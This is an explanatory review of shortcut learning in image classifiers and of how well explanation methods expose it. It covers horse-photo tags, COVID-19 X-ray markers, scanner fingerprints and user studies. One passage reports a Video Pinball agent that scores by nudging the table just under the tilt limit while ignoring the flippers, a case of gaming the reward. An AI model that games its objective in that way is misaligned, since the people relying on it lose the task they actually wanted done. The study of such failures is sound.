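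3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and use the links to find clusters.
4. Look for gaps in the eigenvalues, which indicate how many clusters there are, and inspect the pictures in each cluster.

The eigenvalues come from a matrix L = D − W. The entries of W are the strengths of the links between heatmaps, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each heatmap's links. If we assign a number vᵢ to each heatmap, then

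vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum includes each linked pair once. This is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. When the heatmaps form several groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so there are as many zero eigenvalues as groups.

For example, suppose that four heatmaps form two separate pairs, with a link of strength 1 in each pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two clusters. Real clusters are rarely so separate. A link of strength 0.1 between one member of each pair would change the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, which still leaves a clear gap after the second. (The researchers used a normalised version of L, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

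For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. On inspection, the clusters corresponded to four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in portrait-format pictures
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting the tag in landscape-format pictures.

The tag probably takes up two clusters because it ends up in different places when heatmaps of different shapes are resized to a common one. Counting clusters therefore does not give the number of features the model uses. The researchers also clustered the photographs themselves, but this did not separate out the tagged ones. A tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the heatmaps of a model that relied on it.

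Both models did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but according to their heatmaps, only the Fisher vector model relied on the hurdles. The network relied on the riders' knees and on the horses, which were often shown from the front in mid-jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracy with and without a feature can be misleading when the feature often appears with something else, in this case the horse's pose.

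### The neural network's own shortcut

The researchers already knew about the tag when SpRAy found it. SpRAy's result for the neural network was more impressive. The network had seemed to rely on the objects themselves, and the researchers had found no shortcut when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. But the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps between them, and the heatmaps in one small cluster highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture.

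The researchers had caused this when they prepared the images. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. This usually produced smooth blue strips above and below an aeroplane in flight, and the network had learned to treat such strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

To test this, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and a uniform sky blue lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, noise also lowered the aeroplane score, but sky blue raised it. The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which needed strips at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which needed them at the sides. This fits the explanation well, since the strips in the cluster were also at the top and bottom.

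This shortcut was less serious than the source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the network didn't mainly depend on the strips to recognise aeroplanes, though they expect it might often report an aeroplane if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky. People who knew about such shortcuts and were looking at the right heatmaps had missed this one, which is more worrying for a check on soundness.

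### Is nudging the pinball table cheating?

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game *Video Pinball*. Its training rewarded it for points, and it scored higher than human players. It steered the ball by nudging the table, and the heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers, the paddles that players use to keep the ball from falling out at the bottom.

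The agent first moved the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Its heatmaps highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that count these passes. It then moved the ball to the top left, where it could score repeatedly. The game ends a player's turn for nudging the table too much, but the agent had learned to stay just below the limit.

The paper lists this as an undesired behaviour, alongside the tag and the padding, but its appendix describes the strategy as a clever way to get a high score while playing by the rules. The appendix's view seems right if the task is to score points in this program. Moving the ball through the passages really does earn the points, so the agent doesn't rely on a spurious feature. If the task is to play pinball as people understand it, the method is unsound, because a real table would tilt after a few strong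 nudges. As with the bird classifier that used the background, whether the method is sound depends on the task and not on the explanation. The strategy is legitimate under the current rules, but it could also fail if the game's nudging limit changed.

A similar agent for *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, had a simpler fault. It learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and keep the ball above it, as good human players do. But late in the game, if it lost the ball while the paddle was off to one side, it could get stuck pressing "right" and never launch a new ball. This lowers the score, so it is a failure even by the standard the agent was trained on. The researchers think it had seen too few such situations in training.

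The *Breakout* agent also shows that the choice of explanation method matters. Relevance heatmaps gave more weight to the tunnel as training went on, in line with the agent's change of strategy. Maps based on gradients instead measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output. They gave the tunnel no weight, so someone who used only these maps would have missed the strategy.

### What clustering leaves to human judgement

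Clustering makes it practical to check every picture in a class, and it groups rare cases together so that people are more likely to notice them. But clusters can also reflect harmless differences. When the researchers applied SpRAy to the two games, the clusters mostly corresponded to different phases of play. Someone therefore still has to look at each cluster, work out what its heatmaps have in common, and decide whether that is a sound basis for the answer. This is easy for the tag but harder for water under a boat, because it depends on whether the model will ever need to recognise boats on land.

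*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) partly automates the search by scoring how well separated the clusters are, so that people can inspect the most suspicious classes first. A high score could still come from two sound strategies, such as recognising some ships by their sails and others by their bows. And if a model used the same shortcut on every picture in a class, the heatmaps might form a single cluster, so the class would not stand out. Looking at the average heatmap would then help, at least if the spurious feature always appeared in the same place.

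Some features, such as a colour cast, cover the whole picture, including the object, so a heatmap of the pixels can't show whether the model relies on the colour or the shape. Delzer and Bender explain that SpRAy can sometimes separate such features by clustering relevance from deeper layers of the network, where different units may respond to colour and shape. They also tested whether its clusters could identify which training pictures contain a spurious feature, information that many methods for removing shortcuts require. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex, and when the spurious feature matched the label in nearly every picture.

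## COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the X-ray

In many of the X-ray collections used to train COVID-19 detectors, the source of an image almost always revealed whether it was labelled as COVID-19, whereas only a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had the source tag. In 2020 researchers built thousands of models to identify the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. A good model would have been useful because laboratory tests were scarce in some places and sometimes missed infections. Many papers reported very high scores.

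DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models as these papers described and found that the models mostly relied on shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). The original papers mostly provided training instructions rather than trained models, so the audit covered hundreds of re-created models. It is therefore evidence about the training method, and a particular published model could have behaved somewhat differently.

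### A separate source for each answer

The researchers built two datasets. Dataset I imitated the ones in earlier papers. Its COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which its curators had taken from figures in scientific publications and from websites. Its negative images were 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at a single US centre, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. (A supplementary table counts only 312 of the 408 as positive for COVID-19. Most of the others showed other kinds of pneumonia.)

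Dataset II had 1,596 positive X-rays from 1,015 patients and 96,270 negative ones from 63,939 patients. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The dataset still looked safer, because both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had helped to publish them.

DeGrave and colleagues call this situation near worst-case confounding. In the earlier example, the X-ray tag was misleading in 40 of 800 images, so a model that followed it made some errors in training. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, the source is never misleading, and a model can reach zero error without using the lungs. Developers can't find the problem with worst-group accuracy, because the groups that would reveal it are empty. The source affects many things in an X-ray,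 including its cropping, its contrast and how the patient stood, and any of these could serve as a spurious feature.

In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek explained that methods for reducing such associations do not work when the association is perfect. For example, unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network so that its internal activations contain no information about an image's source. But if the source and the disease always go together, those activations can't contain information about the disease either.

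### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data

The main model was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that many of the earlier papers had used. The researchers first trained it on ImageNet, then on one of the two X-ray datasets, and tested it on held-out images from both. A model that always answered "negative" would be right at least 98% of the time on either dataset, so they reported the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues give these averages over repeated training runs:

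| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset | Share of the AUC above 0.5 that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

The last column follows from the other two and is presumably what the researchers meant by the model losing half of its predictive performance. The Allen School's article says, loosely, that accuracy fell by half. The result for Dataset II surprised the researchers, who had expected images from one region to contain fewer spurious correlations.

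The researchers also tested explanations for the drop other than shortcuts. One was that the network was too complex and had learned accidental details that a simpler model would miss. They tried an older, simpler network and a logistic regression on general image features from a network trained only on ImageNet. These scored between 0.49 and 0.70 on external data, no better than the main model. This shows that complexity was not the main cause of the drop. Simple models may still rely on shortcuts, as simplicity bias would lead one to expect.

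Another possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Authors tend to publish X-rays that clearly show a disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal. Even a sound model might then do worse on the other dataset. The researchers changed the Spanish labels so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external score of a model trained on Dataset II rose from 0.70 to 0.74, less than the variation between training runs.

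### What the attribution maps highlighted

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers used a method called Expected Gradients. It gives pixel i of an X-ray x the score

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

where f is the model's output, x′ is a randomly chosen comparison image, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images and measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the pixel. It multiplies this by the difference between the images at that pixel, then averages over many comparison images and blends. The researchers used negative training images for comparison, so each map explains why the output differs from the output for typical negative images.

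The choice of comparison images can affect a feature's score. Suppose a marker adds 4 to the log-odds in a simple additive model and appears in a quarter of the comparison images. The marker in a new X-ray would get a score of 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3. If every comparison image had the marker, its score would be 0, even though removing it would still change the output by 4. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers got similar maps when they took the comparison images from the external dataset.

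The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. The markers' style differed between the positive and negative sources. Other maps highlighted arrows that authors had added for publication, the edges and corners of the image, the shoulders, the outline of the heart, or the diaphragm. The map for one positive X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19. According to Janizek, a model might seem to behave well to someone who looked at only a handful of X-rays, and the problems became clear only over many.

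Other researchers had found that attribution maps for medical models often fail to highlight the diseased area. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the maps could be unfaithful, or they could be faithful to models that don't rely on the disease. To check their own maps, they took 100 X-rays that the model had classed as negative and replaced the most important 10% of pixels with pixels from an average positive image. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels, although that is a fairly weak test of faithfulness.

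### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

The researchers also made counterfactual images with a CycleGAN, a pair of generative networks that learn to turn one kind of image into another. One network, G, made negative X-rays look positive, and the other, F, did the reverse. Two further networks learned to tell the altered images from real ones, and G and F learned to fool them. Training also kept this quantity small:

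average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖

Here x is a negative X-ray and y is a positive one. The quantity is small when each network can undo the other's changes, which encourages both to preserve the rest of the image.

The altered images had different laterality markers and annotations, and lighter or darker borders. G also made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, and F made them clearer. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that networks can learn genuine features from this data, so the models did not fail because such features were missing. This seems likely, although part of the change in the lungs could reflect a difference in contrast between the collections.

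A CycleGAN learns how two sets of images differ and has no access to the classifier, so the features it changes may not be ones the classifier uses. To check, the researchers gave the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The changes therefore included enough of what the classifiers relied on to reverse their answers. But the CycleGAN changed the markers, borders and lungs together, so this test can't show how much each one mattered.

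### Swapping the markers

To test single features, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image, and in another negative image they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones. The model's outputs were in log-odds, which convert to these probabilities of COVID-19:

| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
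|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image, marker from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image, marker from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Negative image, shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Pasting anything into an X-ray could change a network's score, so for each edit they also made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. For each of the other two edits, about 4 of the 1,000 random patches raised the score more than the edit did.

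The marker therefore had a very large effect on the negative image, taking the model from near certainty to about even odds. But the positive image remained strongly positive with the wrong marker, so the model must also have relied on other features, whether genuine or spurious. These few examples don't establish how often a marker would determine the model's answer.

### Why a good external score is not enough

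DeGrave and colleagues also argue that a model can pass an external test while using a shortcut, because some spurious features work at other hospitals too. They trained one network to recognise a patient's sex and another to recognise the projection, which is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Both networks did almost as well on external data as on data from their training source, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could use sex to improve its score at both without detecting any disease.

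The supplementary table makes it possible to check whether such features pointed the same way in the two datasets:

| | Dataset I, positive source | Dataset I, negative source | Dataset II, positive source | Dataset II, negative source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of women | 35.8% | 43.5% | 43.2% | 50.9% |
| Front-to-back projection | 26.0% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
| Mean age | 57.0 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |

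Sex was related to the label in the same direction in both datasets, since women were less common in the positive source each time. But the difference is small, and a rule that used only sex would score about 0.54 on either dataset. A rule that used only projection would score about 0.77 on Dataset II but 0.43 on Dataset I, where the relationship was reversed. The relationship between age and the label also reversed. These features could easily remain predictive between two other hospitals, but here they can explain little of the external performance.

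The patient's position is a better candidate, because the models relied on it and DeGrave and colleagues found that it differed consistently between positive and negative images in both datasets. They conclude that less than half of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, since about half disappeared on external data and some of the rest was probably due to shortcuts. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much came from genuine signs. A model could also lose some performance because genuine signs look different on unfamiliar equipment.

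A shortcut may mislead doctors even if it works everywhere. DeGrave gave the example of a model that judges from an X-ray that a patient is elderly, and infers that COVID-19 is more likely because it is more common in older people. He said such a shortcut is not wrong in itself, but doctors expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who already knows the patient's age might then count age twice.

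The researchers recommended that each hospital in a study collect both positive and negative images, and that models predict something closer to what an X-ray shows, such as how severe the visible signs are. DeGrave thought few if any doctors were using these models to treat patients. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it outside research.

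### Checking a dataset before training

Later researchers have tried to find such problems before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in contrast and sharpness, which vary with a hospital's equipment and image processing. Cropping out the markers doesn't remove these differences, and they are hard to see in a heatmap because they affect the lungs too.

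Zhang and colleagues trained "shortcut detectives", networks that recognise a single difference between images, such as contrast or sharpness, and nothing about disease. They divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups at random, altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained the detectives to tell the groups apart. They then tested the detectives on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, where positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. The detectives should not have been able to separate these two classes, and they scored close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered the images in one class, the detectives separated the classes perfectly. Few explanation methods are tested this directly on cases where the right answer is known.

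On COVIDx, the public dataset associated with COVID-Net, the detectives scored 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three datasets that medical professionals assembled, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. One of the three took its positives from the same Spanish project as Dataset II, but took its negatives from that project too. This suggests that the problem came from how researchers combined the collections, not from the Spanish images themselves.

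Zhang and colleagues also trained diagnostic models on two datasets of similar size:

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The model with the much lower internal score performed clearly better on X-rays from new hospitals, so a perfect score on this task should raise suspicion. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap, because COVIDx could contain other shortcuts that these checks can't detect.

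*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a more general audit from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, and scores each attribute recorded about the images on utility and detectability. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

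For a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, the results included these:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height remained detectable even though the researchers had resized every image, probably because it indicates which camera or clinic an image came from. They estimated that relying on such an attribute could in the worst case lower a model's AUC by about 0.2. The Jerusalem Post's August 2026 report on the tool, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, describes how this could happen. If a cancer clinic and a general clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often places a ruler beside a tumour, a model can learn to associate the camera and the ruler with cancer. Neither clue would help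 with pictures from a patient's phone.

G-AUDIT can't show whether an attribute is spurious. In the worked example, the X-ray tag gives about 0.71 bits of information about the label and the opacity gives about 0.19. A network could easily detect either, so the audit would flag both. In intensive-care records, one of the easiest attributes to detect was whether a patient was on a ventilator, which is surely relevant to the risk of death.

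The audit also depends on good records. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that one standard field in X-ray files gave the projection in only 56.5% of cases. In those cases, it would have mislabelled a side view as frontal 2.9% of the time. Their tool removes text from X-rays and flags doubtful images for people to review. They also found that a model trained to recognise the projection from unedited X-rays did worse when they removed the text, while models trained on X-rays without text did well with or without it.

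### Recognising the scanner

In the COVID-19 datasets, source and disease almost always went together, so these datasets can't show how much weaker the association would have to be for a model to ignore the source. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the association between device and disease. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. The researchers used calf images of 142 healthy people and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs, taken with two units of the same scanner model.

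A network could tell the devices apart perfectly, even after the researchers corrected for broken sensors and other known faults. With images at several wavelengths, it scored 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, each about 1% of the picture. Recognising the disease was harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

The researchers then selected training sets in which device and disease were correlated to different degrees. At a correlation of 0.5, meaning the device matches the label 75% of the time if both are evenly split, the model did well only on test data with a similar or stronger correlation. It was also biased towards calling people sick if their X-rays came from one device and healthy if they came from the other. Its accuracy for healthy people differed by 50 percentage points between the devices, compared with 7 for a model trained on uncorrelated data. Some bias already appeared at a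 correlation of 0.25, and at 1 the model's answers depended entirely on the device.

The researchers could also check attribution maps, because they knew how strong the shortcut was in each training set. They used a variant of Grad-CAM, which computes a heatmap from the activations and gradients in a network's later layers. When device and disease were uncorrelated, the maps mainly highlighted the central tissue, where signs of the disease should be. As the correlation grew, the maps shifted towards the area above the skin and deep regions prone to noise. When the correlation was perfect, they showed an arc that matched the noise pattern of one device.

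The two devices were different versions of the same device model, so identical devices might be harder to tell apart. Balancing the training data produced a network with no clear bias towards either device, but it meant discarding images, which is a serious loss when the dataset covers fewer than 300 people. Even in that network, the early layers still contained a lot of information about the device. This didn't noticeably affect its diagnoses, but Bender and colleagues warn that it could matter if someone reused the network for another task.

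## Whether people can find a shortcut they have not been told about

The researchers who found the source tag in the horse pictures and the markers in the COVID-19 X-rays were specialists looking for shortcuts. An engineer who checks a model before a hospital uses it may not know which shortcut to look for. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people in that position, and their results seem at first to conflict.

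### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

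They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the model called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered again.

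| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations came from LIME, a method that the same paper introduced. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies in which some patches, chosen at random, are grey. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple linear model g that predicts the output from which patches are visible. The fit minimises

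Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the original model's output for copy z, z′ lists the visible patches, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original picture. The linear model may use only a few patches, and the ones with the largest weights are the explanation. For the husky in snow, they were patches of snow.

LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals but, like a pixel heatmap, it can't show that a model relies on a colour that covers the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

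The students had a fairly easy task. Snow was plainly visible, both of the model's mistakes pointed to it, and almost half of the students had named it before seeing any explanation. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The students also never judged a sound model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have lowered their trust in one as well.

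A second experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Both models sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned to use words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. The researchers trained the other on data from which they had removed many such words. The first model scored higher on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both models, and most correctly picked the one that would do better in the real world, without being told that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. An explanation can identify a spurious feature more explicitly in text than in a picture.

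### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. (People compute "post hoc" explanations after training, for a model that they can't read directly.) The team used hand X-rays labelled with one of five stages of bone development, knee X-rays labelled with a grade of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each dataset, they added a spurious feature to the training images of one class. The feature was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

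To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score. They added the feature to images that the model had not assigned to the planted class and counted how often the model now chose that class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every planted feature and class.

They could then compare the explanations of models whose behaviour they knew. For attribution maps, they used a standard index of how alike two images look, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They had three main measures:

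- Known-signal detection compares a reliant model's map, for an image with the feature, with an ideal map that marks only the feature. High is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps of a reliant and a normal model for images without the feature. High is bad, because a user who sees only such images would have nothing to notice.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps for images with the feature. High is bad, because the normal model then looks as if it relied on the feature. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for a reliant one.

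They tested four attribution methods, starting with maps of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on the way from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network but discards negative signals. These are the results for bone age:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
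|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it, with scores in the latter case above 0.4 for every method and dataset. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71). A user who saw the tag marked would therefore have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably marked the blur, for which known-signal detection did not exceed 0.35 in any dataset.

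Guided backpropagation scored highest for the tag on both detection and false alarms. An earlier "sanity check" by some of the same researchers probably explains why. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced plausible maps. Methods of this type barely respond to changes in the network's later layers, so their maps can't depend much on what those layers have learned.

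The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. On the researchers' scale, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 indicate weak similarity, so most of the reliant models' maps looked different from the normal models' maps even without a tag in the image. But two sound networks might also differ by that much, and a user with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

### Concept scores and influential training images

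Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that computes concept scores. A linear classifier learns to separate images with a concept, such as a hospital tag, from images without it by their activations in one layer of the network. This gives a direction v that stands for the concept. The sensitivity of a class to the concept in a given image is

S = ∇h · v

where ∇h is the gradient of the class's score with respect to the layer's activations. In a layer with just two units, if v is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Moving the activations slightly towards "tag" would then raise the class's score. TCAV summarises these sensitivities over many images of the class.

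When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed which models relied on them, and false alarms were less of a problem than with attribution maps. The scores did not reveal reliance on blur, even when the researchers tested for it. Scores for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, were much the same for models that relied on a shortcut and for normal models, so a user who tested only medically sensible concepts would have had no warning of the shortcut.

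The third type of explanation ranks each training image i by an estimate of how much the loss on test image t would change if i counted for slightly more:

I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This calculation requires a lot of computation and can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers did it for a linear model they had trained to imitate the network.

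If the test image had a tag and the model relied on tags, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. But to find the shortcut this way, someone has to choose a test image with a tag and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality check was also misleading. It measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, and it improved in models that relied on tags, as expected, since all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

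### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

These measures compare explanations by computer, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions with one type of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and did not warn the other. The median ratings were these:

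| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, not warned | Reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been warned about the shortcut did not conclusively reject the model that relied on it, whichever type of explanation they used. Among people who had been warned, only those who used concept scores conclusively rejected the model.

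The paper concludes that the methods were ineffective for people without a warning, which is slightly stronger than the table supports. Unwarned participants gave the reliant model a median rating of 3 with every type of explanation and 4 without one, and these differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they also rated the normal model higher than the reliant one. So these two methods made people more hesitant about the reliant model in particular, though a middling rating probably wouldn't stop anyone from using it. Influential training images only made people more hesitant in general.

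Other user studies that the paper cites were also discouraging. In one, people who could see every coefficient of a linear model of house prices still struggled to spot its mistakes. In another, relevance heatmaps of the kind used on the horse pictures helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers on new images.

The difference from the wolf experiment is smaller than it seems. The students in that experiment could see the snow in the pictures and two revealing mistakes, and the researchers asked them directly how the model worked. They had to pick out the feature the model relied on from a few visible ones.

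### Is the information missing, or do people miss it?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain far more evidence of shortcuts than people notice. They first criticise Adebayo and colleagues' measures. The scores for maps, concepts and training images have different units, so they are not comparable, and each can be hard to interpret on its own. In a test with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, where a perfect method scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the similarity index seems to depend heavily on the kind of image.

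Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted square, stripe or noise pattern, and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the score, and guessing would give 50%.

| Type of explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
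|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With maps of the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images from other classes that did not contain the planted feature. These maps had no obvious sign that a person could use to find a shortcut.

This is good evidence that the maps contain the information. But the classifier was trained on correctly labelled maps from many models with the same planted feature, whereas Adebayo's participants did not know about the feature. To help an engineer with a single suspicious model, such a classifier would have to recognise shortcuts unlike any in its training data, which this experiment did not test.

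Another possible objection is that Adebayo and colleagues chose weak attribution methods, since all four rely on gradients. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner compared a wider range of methods on chest X-rays in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). The task was to detect an enlarged heart, and they planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction in 0% to 100% of the positive training images. For test images in which the planted feature changed the model's answer, they measured how many of the feature's pixels were among the 10% that the explanation ranked highest.

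SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates each region's average contribution over many combinations of the other regions. Attri-Net is a classifier that first draws a map for each disease and then bases its answer on the maps, so the explanation is part of the model, as with the additive pneumonia model. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, which only Attri-Net marked in a way that people could easily interpret. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the model relied on the feature.

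The choice of method therefore matters a lot. However, Sun and colleagues knew where each feature was and scored the maps by computer. They call experiments with people the ultimate test but leave them for future work.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some questions, certain attribution methods can do no better than guessing. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for some comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, as does Expected Gradients, the method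 DeGrave and colleagues used on the COVID-19 models.

Completeness ties the scores to the comparison inputs, which may be very different from the input being explained. Suppose three models judge an X-ray partly by the brightness of a watermark. The brightness is 0.5 in this X-ray and 0 in the comparison image. The table gives the watermark's contribution to each model's output at several levels of brightness.

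| Model | At 0 (comparison) | At 0.4 | At 0.5 (this X-ray) | At 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
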